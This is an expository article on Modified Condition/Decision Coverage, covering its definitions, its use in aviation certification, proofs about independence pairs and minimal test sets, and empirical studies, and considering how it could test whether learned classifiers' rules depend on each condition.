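# Modified Condition/Decision Coverage as a test of whether a learned classifier's rules depend on each condition

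## What the criterion requires, and the learned rules it might be applied to

Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program's logic. It applies where a program combines several true-or-false conditions into one decision, such as "approve the loan if the applicant has enough income or a guarantor, and has no recent default". For full MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. The measure comes from aviation, where certification authorities look for it in software whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

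Rules of this kind can also be learned. A learned classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories (approve or reject, pedestrian or no pedestrian) using rules that a training procedure has derived from examples. A condition in such a rule may have no effect on the answer, though readers will normally assume that every condition matters. Aviation engineers have had a way to check this in hand-written code since the early 1990s. Whether the same check works on learned rules depends on some fine details of what it requires.

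### Conditions, decisions and tests

The standard definitions come from DO-178B, a guidance document on airborne software that the American standards body RTCA issued in 1992. A *condition* is a true-or-false expression that contains no logical operator, such as "income above 3" or "a guarantor has signed". The logical operators are "and", "or", "not" and "xor" (exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). A *decision* is a logical expression built from one or more conditions, whose outcome the program acts on. It need not be in an if-statement. Hayhurst and Veerhusen point out in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that a line which only stores the value of "A or B" in a variable also contains a decision.

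A *test* consists of input values and the output that a correct program would produce for them. A string of letters gives the values of the conditions, so TFT means that the first and third are true and the second is false. *Coverage* is the share of listed items that a set of tests has exercised. Coverage measures differ mainly in what they list, which may be the program's statements, its decisions or the conditions inside those decisions.

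MC/DC treats a comparison between numbers as a single condition and does not check whether its threshold is correct. For the condition "x is at most 5000", tests at −30,000 and 30,000 make it true once and false once, which is enough for MC/DC. But Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, observe that a program with 500 in place of 5000 would pass both tests. They recommend testing slightly below the threshold, slightly above it and exactly on it. This gap is larger for learned rules, since training picks the thresholds as well as the conditions.

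### From statement coverage to multiple condition coverage

*Statement coverage*, the weakest of the usual measures, requires every statement to run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate its weakness with two lines of code. The first divides z by x if x is above 1 and y is 0. The second adds 1 to z if z is 2 or y is above 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement, changing z to 2 and then to 3. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the test would still give 3.

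The stronger measures deal with the logic of decisions, and "A or B" is enough to tell them apart.

*Decision coverage* requires each decision to be true at least once and false at least once. The tests TF and FF meet this requirement, but B is false in both, so a program that used only A would pass.

*Condition coverage* requires each condition to take both values. The tests TF and FT satisfy it, but the decision is true in both. If this were a loan rule, a program that approved everybody would pass both tests.

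*Condition/decision coverage* combines those two requirements. The tests TT and FF satisfy it, but A and B change together, so these tests cannot establish which of them changed the outcome.

MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition independently affects the outcome. Two tests that show this for a condition form its *independence pair*. Between the two tests, the condition and the outcome both change, while the other conditions either stay fixed or cannot affect the outcome. The strict "unique-cause" form of MC/DC requires the other conditions to stay fixed; the looser "masking" form does not. For "A or B", the pair for A is FF and TF, and the pair for B is FF and FT. Both pairs use FF, so there are three tests in all.

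*Multiple condition coverage* requires every combination of values, so it adds TT.

There are sixteen possible rules on two conditions. The last column of this table lists the rules, other than "A or B" itself, that give the expected answer on every test in the row.

| Measure | Tests for "A or B" | Wrong rules that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | TF, FF | A; A and not B; A xor B |
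| Condition coverage | TF, FT | A xor B; not (A and B); always true |
| Condition/decision coverage | TT, FF | A; B; A and B |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | A xor B |
| Multiple condition coverage | TT, TF, FT, FF | none |

Part of the improvement at MC/DC comes from running a third test, but the kind of wrong rule that passes is more informative. Each of the three measures above MC/DC in the table passes at least one rule that ignores a condition. The only wrong rule that passes the MC/DC tests is "A xor B", which depends on both A and B.

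### The approval rule in full

Let A be "income above 3", B "a guarantor has signed" and C "no default in the past year". The rule is "(A or B) and C", and its three conditions can take eight combinations of values.

A pair of tests can show that income matters only if B is false, because with a guarantor the first half of the rule holds whatever the income. C must also be true, because an applicant with a default is rejected regardless. That leaves one possible pair, TFT (approve) and FFT (reject). The same reasoning for the guarantor leaves only FTT (approve) and FFT (reject). The two pairs share FFT, so three tests cover both conditions. For C, the first half of the rule must hold in both tests, which allows three pairs: TTT with TTF, TFT with TFF, or FTT with FTF. Since TFT is already in the set, adding TFF completes a pair with only one more test.

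| Test | Income (A) | Guarantor (B) | No default (C) | Outcome | Part of the pair for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | yes | no | yes | approve | A, C |
| FFT | no | no | yes | reject | A, B |
| FTT | no | yes | yes | approve | B |
| TFF | yes | no | no | reject | C |

So four tests are enough, rather than eight. In general, the strict form needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while multiple condition coverage needs 2ⁿ.

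These four tests would expose a program that had dropped any one of the conditions. Without C it would approve TFF, without B it would reject FTT, and without A it would reject TFT. The obvious pair of tests, one perfect applicant (TTT) and one hopeless one (FFF), would give full condition/decision coverage, but a program that checked only for defaults would pass both. FFF contributes nothing to MC/DC here, since changing any single condition still leaves the applicant rejected. The four tests would not catch a program that rejected applicants with both income and a guarantor, because none of them includes that combination.

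The result also depends on how the rule is divided into decisions. Suppose the programmer splits the rule over two lines, first storing "A or B" as "can pay" and then approving if "can pay and C". The rule is now two decisions with two conditions each, and MC/DC applies to each separately. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which the three tests TFT, FTF and FFT cover both small decisions but not the original one. The only applicant in those tests who relies on a guarantor also has a default and is rejected, so the tests never show that a guarantor can secure a loan.

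### Why aviation adopted it

John Chilenski of Boeing and Steven Miller of Rockwell developed MC/DC. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) presents it as a way to meet the need for extensive testing of complex logical expressions in safety-critical software. DO-178B, which had already adopted the criterion by then, assigns software to levels according to how bad a failure would be. It sets statement coverage as an objective for levels A to C, decision coverage for levels A and B, and MC/DC only for level A, where misbehaviour could be catastrophic.

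Its successor, DO-178C, kept MC/DC when it appeared in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way of showing compliance, though not the only one, in a circular still in force, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 also calls for MC/DC, according to Kvalsvik (2025) in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*. Kvalsvik reports that the Green Hills compiler could measure MC/DC from 2019, Clang from 2023 and GCC from 2024, the last through Kvalsvik's own work.

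MC/DC does not require every combination of inputs because large decisions have too many to test. A decision with 36 inputs has about 69 billion combinations, and Hayhurst and colleagues calculate that running them all at 100 tests a second would take 21.79 years. The minimum of 37 tests for strict MC/DC would take less than half a second at the same rate.

Decisions of that size do exist. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, extracted the logical expressions from the level A software of five airborne systems on two airplane models. The NASA tutorial gives the counts:

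| Conditions in the expression | Number of expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 |
| 2 | 2,262 |
| 3 | 685 |
| 4 | 391 |
| 5 | 131 |
| 6–10 | 219 |
| 11–15 | 35 |
| 16–20 | 36 |
| 21–35 | 4 |
| 36–76 | 2 |

About four-fifths of these 20,256 expressions have a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires only a true outcome and a false one. Fewer than 300 have more than five conditions. Five conditions give only 32 combinations, so exhaustive testing looks feasible for nearly all of this code, and the argument for a criterion that needs fewer tests depends on the long expressions at the bottom of the table. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, however, 74% of respondents called the cost of meeting the MC/DC requirement substantial or nearly prohibitive.

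### Coverage is a check on the tests

Under DO-178B, engineers are supposed to write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then examine which parts of the code's logic the tests exercised. The standard does not tell them to write tests from the code to fill in a table of independence pairs. If the tests leave some of the logic unexercised, there may be too few tests, a requirement may never have been written down, or the code may contain something that no requirement calls for.

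Chilenski goes furthest, arguing that the main purpose of such coverage is to check and improve the testing process, and that any errors found along the way are a bonus. The report's example is a textbook program that takes three side lengths and identifies the type of triangle they form. The requirements have the program check first that the lengths make a valid triangle, and then work out the type. One programmer may follow that order, while another may work out the type first and then check validity separately for each type. Tests that suit the first program can leave some of the second program's checks unexercised, and the requirements would not reveal the gap. Chilenski's remedy is to improve how engineers derive tests from requirements, because tests written straight from the code show how the system behaves rather than how it should behave.

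This is also why you can't tell from a coverage figure whether an outcome is right. Suppose the lender wanted "(A or B) and C" but the programmer typed "not ((A or B) and C)", so that the program approves exactly the people it should reject. The same four tests still contain an independence pair for every condition, so coverage is still 100%, even though all four outcomes are wrong. Finding the error requires comparing the outcomes with an *oracle*, the testing term for whatever supplies the correct output of a test. The abstract by Chilenski and Miller requires each condition to affect the outcome "independently and correctly", but a coverage tool can establish only independence.

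For aircraft software, the requirements serve as the oracle, meaning they determine the correct output for each test. A learned classifier often has no written rule to check against, only labeled examples. If a tester changes one condition in an example, the new case has no label, and someone has to decide what it should be.

### Three kinds of learned logic

Decision trees and rule lists are closest to ordinary code. A *decision tree* checks one condition at a time, follows the branch for that result, and ends at a prediction. The approval rule makes a small tree that checks the income first. If the income is high enough, the tree checks for a default; if not, it checks for a guarantor and, if there is one, then checks for a default. A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025),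 in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe Fold-SE, which extracts logical rules for classification from tables of categories and numbers.

In both forms the conditions are visible, and a tester can set each one by choosing the input, at least where the conditions do not constrain one another. Both forms also closely resemble program logic. Kvalsvik notes that a decision tree can represent any logical expression, and GCC measures MC/DC on a compressed version of such a graph. The tester must still decide what counts as one decision. If a tree is written as nested if-statements, each decision has only one condition, and full MC/DC means only that the tests have taken every branch. To learn whether the prediction depends on the guarantor, a tester has to treat the whole route from input to prediction as one decision.

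A *neural network* has no such expressions to read. It consists of *neurons* arranged in *layers*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which is passed to the next layer. The last layer's activations give the prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the examples.

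The code that runs a basic network is mostly multiplication and addition, in the same order for every input. Measuring MC/DC on that code would reveal very little about what the network has learned, which is stored in the weights. A network might reproduce the approval rule perfectly without any one neuron that represents "income above 3". Applying MC/DC to networks therefore requires choosing what to count as a condition, such as whether a neuron's activation is above zero, and justifying that choice.

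Delvecchio and colleagues reserve the term *neuro-symbolic system* for methods that join neural networks to symbolic components such as logical rules or solvers. Typically, the network takes raw input, such as a photograph, and estimates whether certain *concepts* hold. A concept is a property with a human name, such as "pedestrian present". Explicit rules then use those concepts as their conditions.

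One of the systems in their survey, which Dong and colleagues built in 2024, detects misinformation that combines text and pictures. Its network estimates whether the image has been manipulated, whether it is inconsistent with the text, and whether it comes from another context. A rule labels the item fake if any of these conditions holds. This is an "or" with three conditions, so MC/DC needs four tests, one with all three false and three with exactly one true. But the tester supplies only a picture and a caption, and the network determines the three truth values. To test manipulation alone, the tester needs an item that the network rates as manipulated but not as inconsistent or taken from another context. Such an item may be hard to find if the network tends to confuse manipulation with reuse, and the rule can't be used to check whether the network's estimate was right.

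In NeSyFOLD, another system in the survey, people do not choose the conditions in advance. The system derives rules for classifying images from the on-or-off activity of kernels, the pattern detectors inside an image network, and attaches human-readable names to the kernels only afterwards. A tester could find images that switch one of those kernels on and off, and could perhaps show that the classification changes with it, but the kernel's name might still be wrong.

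## What can be proved about the criterion

If a rule is written down, a tester can calculate, before running any tests, whether a condition has an independence pair. Most of what is known for certain about MC/DC follows from this short calculation, including some limits that matter more for learned rules than for flight software.

### The Boolean difference

Treat the decision as a function f of its n conditions. The *Boolean difference* of f with respect to condition i compares the outcome when i is true with the outcome when i is false, while the other conditions stay as they are:

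Dᵢ = f(with condition i true) ⊕ f(with condition i false)

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, so Dᵢ is true in exactly those settings of the other conditions where flipping i flips the outcome. The approval rule, "(A or B) and C", reduces to C when A is true and to "B and C" when A is false. These differ only when C is true and B is false, so the difference for A is "C and not B". Only one setting satisfies that, which is why income (A) had only one possible pair, TFT and FFT. The difference for C is "A or B", which three settings satisfy, so C had three possible pairs.

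A condition is *essential* if its Boolean difference is true in at least one setting. In Chilenski's example, "(A and B) or (A and not B)", B is not essential. The rule reduces to A whether B is true or false, so the Boolean difference for B is false in every setting and no test can show that B matters. If every combination of truth values can occur, a condition has a pair exactly when it is essential.

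### Conditions that constrain one another

Often some combinations of condition values cannot occur. A combination is *feasible* if some real input produces it. A strict (unique-cause) pair for condition i needs a setting of the other conditions that makes Dᵢ true and forms a feasible combination both with i true and with i false.

In "x above 3 and x above 5", the difference for the first condition is "x above 5". A pair would therefore need an x that is above 5 but not above 3, which is impossible. The first condition is essential in the Boolean formula, but removing it leaves the rule's output unchanged for every x. Coupled conditions can still have pairs. In "x above 3 and not x above 5", x = 2 and x = 4 form a pair for the lower limit, and x = 4 and x = 6 form one for the upper.

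Chilenski calls conditions *strongly coupled* when changing one always changes the other, as with the two comparisons in "(X = 0 and A) or (X ≠ 0 and B)". Neither comparison can have a strict pair, but both affect the result. Without "X ≠ 0", for example, the rule would accept every input where B is true. So when a condition has no strict pair, it may have no effect on the result, or it may be a condition that affects it but can't be changed alone.

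The masking form helps tell these cases apart. It requires condition i and the outcome to differ between the two tests, and Dᵢ to be true in both, but the other conditions can change. In the example, when A is true and B is false, changing X from 0 to 1 changes the outcome from true to false. "X ≠ 0" also changes, but this cannot affect the outcome because B is false, so the two tests are a masking pair for "X = 0".

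For rules made only of "and", "or" and "not", a missing masking pair has just one explanation, provided that each occurrence of a condition counts separately. A single occurrence can push the outcome in only one direction. Say that making it true can turn the outcome from false to true but never the reverse. Now look for two feasible tests, one with the occurrence true and one with it false, with its Boolean difference true in both. If both tests exist, their outcomes are true and false, and they form a masking pair. If the one with the occurrence false does not exist, then the occurrence has no effect whenever it is false, and writing "true" in its place would change no feasible outcome. The same reasoning works the other way round. So an occurrence lacks a masking pair exactly when a constant could replace it. (This holds for one occurrence at a time: in "A or A" either copy can go, but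 not both.)

Chilenski found an expression of this kind in flight code. With its variables renamed, it reads "(flag and x > y − u) or (not flag and x > y)", where u is never negative. Any x above y is also above y − u, so "not flag" has no pair under any form of MC/DC, and an engineer could therefore delete it without changing any outcome. People who search learned trees for redundant conditions are looking for much the same thing.

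Strong coupling is rare in the flight code that Chilenski examined, appearing in 72 of 20,256 expressions, but that rate is a poor guide to learned rules. Only about 32% of the conditions in that code were comparisons between values such as numbers, and the rest were plain true-or-false variables. In a decision tree trained on numerical data, every condition is a comparison, and the tree may compare the same quantity with several thresholds.

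### Three forms on one expression

DO-178B counts each occurrence of a condition as a distinct condition, so in "(A and B) or (A and C)" the input A feeds two conditions. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (Kauffman, Moreno and Fischmeister, 2024) includes this distinction between inputs and conditions in its definitions. The same expression separates the unique-cause and masking forms from a third, combined form, which Chilenski traces to Chilenski and Miller (1994). The combined form allows masking only for strongly coupled conditions and holds everything else fixed.

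| Condition | Unique-cause | Combined | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in "A and B" | no pair | TTF with FTF | TTF with FTF or FTT |
| A in "A and C" | no pair | TFT with FFT | TFT with FFT or FTT |
| B | TTF with TFF | TTF with TFF | TTF with TFF |
| C | TFT with TFF | TFT with TFF | TFT with TFF |
| Smallest full set | impossible | 5 tests | 4 tests |

The masking form saves a test because FTT can serve both occurrences of A.

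The same rule can also be written "A and (B or C)", which has three conditions and can be fully covered with four tests, even under the strict form of the criterion. A longer version has one "and" term for each of the three settings that make the rule true (TFT, TTF and TTT). It contains nine condition occurrences, four of which have no qualifying pair of tests under any form of the criterion. Coverage therefore depends on how the rule is written as well as on the function it computes, so two learned rule sets that always make the same predictions can get different scores.

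An expression is *singular* if each condition appears in it once and all of them matter. Nearly all the expressions in the flight code are singular, but few logical functions can be written this way. Of the 65,536 functions of four conditions, Chilenski counts 2,154 that a singular expression can represent. No singular expression can represent even a two-out-of-three vote. People tend to write singular expressions because they are easy to read, but a training procedure does not favor them for that reason.

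Chilenski recommends the masking form, mainly because it is easier to satisfy. Flight-code expressions with six conditions had an average of 35.6 masking pairs per condition, compared with 4.3 strict pairs. The masking form also seemed to catch almost as many faults. When Chilenski planted faults in generated singular expressions with four conditions, the smallest strict test sets caught 94.8% of them and the smallest masking test sets caught 94.5%.

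### Short-circuit evaluation

Many programming languages stop evaluating an expression once its result is known. If A is false in "A and B", the program never evaluates B. In *Formalization and Comparison of MCDC and Object Branch Coverage Criteria*, Comar, Guitton and colleagues treat unevaluated conditions as masked and require all evaluated conditions except the one of interest to stay fixed.

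With short-circuit code, checking that the compiled program has taken every branch in both directions cannot replace checking the pairs, although engineers long accepted it as equivalent to MC/DC. For "(A and B) or C", the tests TT–, TFT and F–F take every branch both ways, where the dash marks a condition that the program does not evaluate. But the outcome is true in both of the tests that evaluate B, so they give no evidence that B matters.

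The program can reach C by two routes, either because A is false or because A is true and B is false. Comar and colleagues prove that, for conditions that are not coupled, branch coverage guarantees MC/DC if and only if there is a single route to each condition, which makes the evaluation diagram a tree. They also construct decisions of any length for which three tests cover every branch. Decisions with more than one route to a condition seem to be uncommon in practice. The group's own coverage tool had four among its 1,026 decisions.

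The theorem does not imply that covering every branch of a learned decision tree is enough to satisfy the criterion, because a learned tree can check the same condition in several places. The approval tree checks for a default on two branches. The tests TTT, TTF, FTT, FTF and FFF take every branch of that tree, but they contain no pair for income, since both tests in such a pair need B false and C true.

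### The smallest possible test sets

The n + 1 minimum for strict pairs has a geometric proof. The 2ⁿ settings are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each edge joins two settings that differ in one condition. Two conditions give a square, and three give an ordinary cube. A strict pair for condition i is an edge in direction i.

A full set of tests contains at least one such edge for every condition. Choosing one per condition gives n edges, each in a different direction. These edges cannot form a loop, because a loop returns to its starting corner. Every condition that changes along it would have to change back, which would take a second edge in the same direction. Edges without loops form one or more separate pieces, each with one more corner than it has edges. The n edges therefore touch at least n + 1 corners, and each corner is a test. In the approval rule, the edges form a chain,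 TFF–TFT–FFT–FTT, which changes C, then A, then B.

Singular expressions made of "and", "or" and "not" can always reach this minimum. Given minimal sets for P and Q, a set for "P and Q" combines all of P's tests, with Q fixed at one of its true tests, and all of Q's tests, with P fixed at one of its true tests. Each pair of tests that showed a condition's independent effect still does, and the two batches share one test, so the total is again one more than the number of conditions. For "or", the construction is the same except that the other part is held false.

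*An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) presents Robin's Rule, a procedure that automatically builds a table of n + 1 tests from the structure of a singular expression. It takes time proportional to n² and doesn't need to list all 2ⁿ combinations. Lee tried it on 25 expressions, 15 derived from the specification of the airborne collision-avoidance system TCAS II, and the commercial tool VectorCAST confirmed full coverage for every one.

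A minimal set can fail, however, when one of its tests cannot occur. *EQ-Robin* (Lee and Nam, 2025) gives a six-test set for "(a and (not b or not c) and d) or e" in which the only pair for a is TTFTF and FTFTF. If FTFTF cannot occur, the set no longer shows that a matters, even though the rule is unchanged. The method reorders and regroups the expression without changing its meaning, applies Robin's Rule to each version, and stops at the first set in which every test is feasible. If it finds none, it adds tests. In this example, FFTTF could show that a matters instead, because it forms a pair for a with TFTTF, which is already in the set. A tester working with learned thresholds will probably need such repairs often.

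Masking lowers the minimum to 2√n, rounded up. In a singular expression made of "and", "or" and "not", one pair of tests can serve only one condition, and each pair joins a test with a true outcome to a test with a false one. With p tests of the first kind and q of the second there are at most p × q pairs, so p × q must be at least n. The sum p + q is then smallest when p and q are equal, at 2√n. The rule "(A or B) and (C or D)" reaches this limit, with four tests for four conditions:

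| | FFTT (false) | TTFF (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **TFTF (true)** | pair for A | pair for C |
| **FTFT (true)** | pair for B | pair for D |

The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions, n. For the longest expression in Chilenski's flight code, which has 76 conditions, the minimum falls from 77 tests to 18. Few real expressions allow a reduction, though. Among the roughly 20,000 with up to six conditions, only 85 had a masking test set smaller than n + 1.

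### What the outcomes prove about an unknown rule

A strict pair for condition i consists of two inputs that differ only in i and produce different outcomes. It proves that whatever produced the outcomes depends on i, even if nobody can read the rule and the tester has only the outcomes.

A masking pair does not prove dependence, because only the written expression shows that the other changes were harmless. The four tests in the table above give full masking coverage of "(A or B) and (C or D)", but a classifier that ignores B and D and answers true whenever A and C have the same value would pass all four. The masking form therefore suits trees and rule lists, whose logic can be inspected. A tester who can only run a neural network needs strict pairs to show that its output depends on a condition.

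Even a strict pair proves dependence in only one setting. Chilenski's description is that each condition must be able to affect the system's behavior "in at least one operational context". The tests TF, FT and FF give full strict coverage of both "A or B" and "A xor B", and the two rules produce the same results on all three. Yet the Boolean difference for A is "not B" under the first rule and always true under the second. If A is a high income and B is having a guarantor in a loan decision, a guarantor makes income irrelevant under the first rule but makes a high income grounds for rejection under the second.

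The number of rules that give the same results on every test grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Five conditions allow 2³² different rules, and a minimal strict set fixes the outcome for six of the 32 settings. That leaves 2²⁶ rules, about 67 million, that pass every test, and all of them depend on all five conditions.

Chilenski also estimates the chance of catching an error by assuming that the faulty program computes a logical function picked at random. For four conditions and five tests, the chance is about 97%. Chilenski acknowledges that the formula reflects only how many tests are run, and leaves open whether the MC/DC rules choose better tests than chance does. Any five different tests would score the same, so the estimate can't be used as evidence for the pairs themselves.

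### Which mistakes the tests must catch

Real mistakes are not random functions. Kuhn (1998), in *Fault Classes and Error Detection in Specification Based Testing*, takes particular kinds of mistake and calculates the settings in which each one changes the outcome. Kuhn's example has the form "(A and B) or C":

| Mistake | Settings with a wrong outcome |
|---|---|
| C typed in place of B | TTF |
| B negated | TTF, TFF |
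| "A and B" negated | TTF, TFF, FTF, FFF |

Each row contains the one above it. Kuhn proves that this nesting holds for any rule written as "and" terms joined by "or", as long as the mistakes involve the same condition. A test that catches a replaced condition will also catch the negation of that condition, and a test that catches the negation will also catch the negation of the terms containing the condition. This fits earlier experiments, in which tests caught replaced conditions less often than negated ones. *Comparison of Fault Classes in Specification-Based Testing* (Okun, Black and Yesha) proves that the nesting holds for expressions of any form, and *An extended fault class hierarchy for specification-based testing* (Lau and Yu) extends it to more kinds of mistake. *Test conditions for fault classes in Boolean specifications* (Kapoor and Bowen) gives necessary and sufficient conditions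 for detecting mistakes, also for expressions of any form.

The settings that expose a negated condition are exactly those where its Boolean difference is true. This links Kuhn's analysis to MC/DC, which Kapoor and Bowen (2004), in *A formal analysis of MCDC and RCDC test criteria*, examine directly by deriving detection conditions for six kinds of fault. For a singular expression made of "and", "or" and "not", several guarantees follow from the definition of a pair, assuming that the tests fit the intended rule and the program contains a single mistake:

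- **A negated condition.** Both tests in its pair give the wrong outcome.
- **An omitted condition.** Leaving a condition out amounts to fixing it at true or false, and one test in its pair has the opposite value.
- **"And" typed for "or", or the reverse.** A pair for a condition on one side of an "and" holds the other side true. When the condition's own side is false, "or" would give true instead. The argument for the reverse mistake is the mirror image.
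- **A condition replaced by another from the same decision.** In a strict pair the intended condition takes both values while the other stays fixed, so the two disagree in one of the tests.

The last guarantee fails under masking, because the other condition may change along with the intended one. The tests TFTT, FFTF, FTTF, FTFF and FTFT give full masking coverage of "(A or B) and (C or D)", but a program with D typed in place of A passes them all.

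Strict pairs can miss an extra condition. For "(A and B) or (C and D)", the tests TTTF, FTTF, TFTF, FTTT and FTFT form a full strict set. The program "(A and B and C) or (C and D)" passes all five, although it wrongly adds C to the first half. A tool that measures coverage of the program's own code would report that the extra C has no pair, because no test has A and B true with C false.

If the code omits a condition, by contrast, the tool can't list it, so only tests written from the requirements can reveal the gap. Omissions are common. Kuhn cites an investigation by Brian Marick in which they made up about half of the faults in bug reports posted on Usenet.

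### Why random tests find pairs slowly

In a rule that joins 20 conditions with "and", each condition affects the result only when the other 19 are all true, which is one of their 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible settings. A tester who knows the rule needs only 21 tests, one with every condition true and 20 with a different single condition false. If each condition is instead set to true or false at random with equal chances, finding all 21 takes about 3.8 million tests on average.

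Flipping a condition in randomly chosen cases has the same problem. A tester who flips one condition of this rule in 10,000 random settings has a 98% chance of never seeing the outcome change, even though the rule depends on that condition.

These figures depend on both the rule and the data. If the 20 conditions were joined by "xor", every flip would change the outcome. If each condition in the "and" rule were true 90% of the time, independently of the others, the other 19 would all be true in about 14% of cases, and a tester would soon see the effect in ordinary data. With a written rule, a tester can avoid the problem by solving for a setting that makes the Boolean difference true. A network has no written expression to solve, and a long run of flips without effect is weak evidence that a condition does not matter.

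## Experiments on conventional software

The guarantees about negated or omitted conditions assume that one formula contains a single mistake and that the tester can see that formula's outcome. Real programs contain many decisions, and the effect of one can disappear before it reaches anything the tester checks. Many real mistakes also lie outside logical expressions. In experiments on working software, the results for MC/DC are more mixed than the proofs alone would suggest.

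### The HETE-2 satellite

Companies seldom publish how they test aircraft software, so people long argued about whether MC/DC justified its cost with very little data. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, applied the criterion to the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small satellite that MIT was building for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. The software was about 6,000 lines of C that kept the satellite pointing the right way, and a failure in it could have ended the mission.

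The first round of tests was based on the specification alone. For each of the software's ten modes, a simulator supplied the sun's direction, the magnetic field and the satellite's motion, and the tests checked that the software changed mode at the right moment and sent the right commands. These functional tests found a threshold a thousand times too large, a missing absolute value and a required delay that the program sometimes skipped. Coverage tools then listed what the tests had not exercised, and Dupuy and Leveson added tests until the suite achieved MC/DC.

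Most of the unexercised code handled errors, such as failed sensors, impossible modes and a clock that jumped backwards. Most of it was correct, but an invalid magnetometer value crashed the program because the code used a pointer it had never set. The software also discarded the readings from all the sun sensors when one reported an error, which is reasonable during a brief interruption but not after a permanent failure.

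The most important error concerned the solar paddles. An early version of the code recorded them as 0 (stowed) or 1 (deployed). A later version used four bits, one per paddle, so "all deployed" became 15. Several places in the code still compared the value with 1, so when the paddles were deployed, the software used the wrong values for the satellite's rotational inertia. The right and wrong values were so close that nobody had noticed the error in the simulations.

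These results support checking what a set of tests has left out, but it is less clear how much MC/DC added beyond simpler measures. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, so MC/DC was rarely stricter than decision coverage. Decision coverage could also have exposed the paddle error, though Dupuy and Leveson attribute that to luck, because the expression involved used "or" where a similar one used "and". They credit MC/DC alone with finding one problem, which came to light because the criterion required a test of an expression's second condition. That problem would have done no damage in flight.

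The coverage analysis and extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Nobody spent the same time writing more functional tests, so we can't tell from the study whether those would have found the same errors.

### One expression or several

HETE-2's programmers mostly wrote nested if-statements instead of long logical expressions, which made MC/DC easy to achieve. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, measured how this kind of choice affects the tests. Their small example has the same form as the loan approval rule (a high income or a guarantor, and no recent default). In loan terms, one version writes the whole rule on a single line, and the other first stores the result of "high income or guarantor" as "can pay".

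The tests TFF, FTF, FFT and TTT give full MC/DC of the two-line version. Now suppose the lender wanted applicants to have both a high income and a guarantor, and the programmer typed "or" by mistake:

| Test | "Can pay" as typed | "Can pay" as intended | Final answer as typed | Final answer as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | yes | no | reject | reject |
| FTF | yes | no | reject | reject |
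| FFT | no | no | reject | reject |
| TTT | yes | yes | approve | approve |

The mistake gives "can pay" the wrong value in two tests, but both applicants have a default, so the second line rejects them anyway. A tester who sees only the final answers finds nothing wrong, even though coverage is 100%. Full coverage of the one-line version requires the tests TFT and FTT, and either of them exposes the mistake. The two programs compute the same function, so whether full coverage guarantees that the tests expose the mistake depends only on how the programmer laid out the expression.

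Gay and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins. Two manage cockpit displays, and two choose the vertical and lateral modes of a flight guidance system. For each system, the team produced a split version with many short expressions and a combined version with a few long ones. A model checker, a program that searches for inputs meeting a stated requirement, generated tests for masking MC/DC on each version. The team trimmed these tests into 100 smaller sets without losing coverage. They then planted between 912 and 8,145 faults per system, one at a time, for example by changing an operator, a constant or a variable.

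The table gives median results when all the tests run on the split version and the tester compares only the program's outputs.

| System | Tests needed (split / combined) | Faults found by split-version tests | By an equal number of combined-version tests | By all combined-version tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 / 450 | 1.5% | 25.0% | 75.5% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 / 250 | 85.0% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
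| Vertical modes | 68 / 334 | 51.2% | 74.4% | 90.2% |
| Lateral modes | 28 / 63 | 61.0% | 72.2% | 82.6% |

Part of the improvement comes from running more tests. But the fourth column compares equal numbers of tests, and the combined-version tests still do better on every system. The tests that fully covered the split versions reached 13%, 53%, 32% and 68% of the achievable coverage on the combined versions.

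The combined version can also expose logic that has no effect. In the lateral-mode system, one condition had an independence pair within its own short expression but none when that expression was part of the larger one. Gay and colleagues identify the condition as dead code. A learned tree written as nested if-statements is an extreme case of the split version, so it could hide useless conditions in the same way.

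The differences may be smaller for tests that people write. The model checker tends to change only the necessary inputs and leave the rest at false or zero. An engineer working from requirements would probably try more varied cases.

### Following an effect to the output

The tests found only 1.5% of the faults in the first display manager, mostly because later logic hid the faults' effects from the seven outputs. When Gay and colleagues compared all 576 variables in the split version instead, equally small test sets found 72% of the faults. Comparing every variable is rarely practical, because somebody has to state the correct value of each one for each test.

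Whalen, Gay and colleagues, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2013), changed the criterion instead. They call an expression *observable* in a test if replacing its value, and leaving the rest of the program alone, would change an output. Observable MC/DC requires two tests for each condition c:

- one in which forcing c to true changes the program's output;
- one in which forcing c to false changes the program's output.

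Condition c must be false in the first test and true in the second, or forcing it would change nothing. Masking MC/DC has the same two requirements, but only for the outcome of the decision that contains c. In the two-line loan program, TFF would no longer count as evidence about income, because setting income to false changes "can pay" but the applicant is still rejected.

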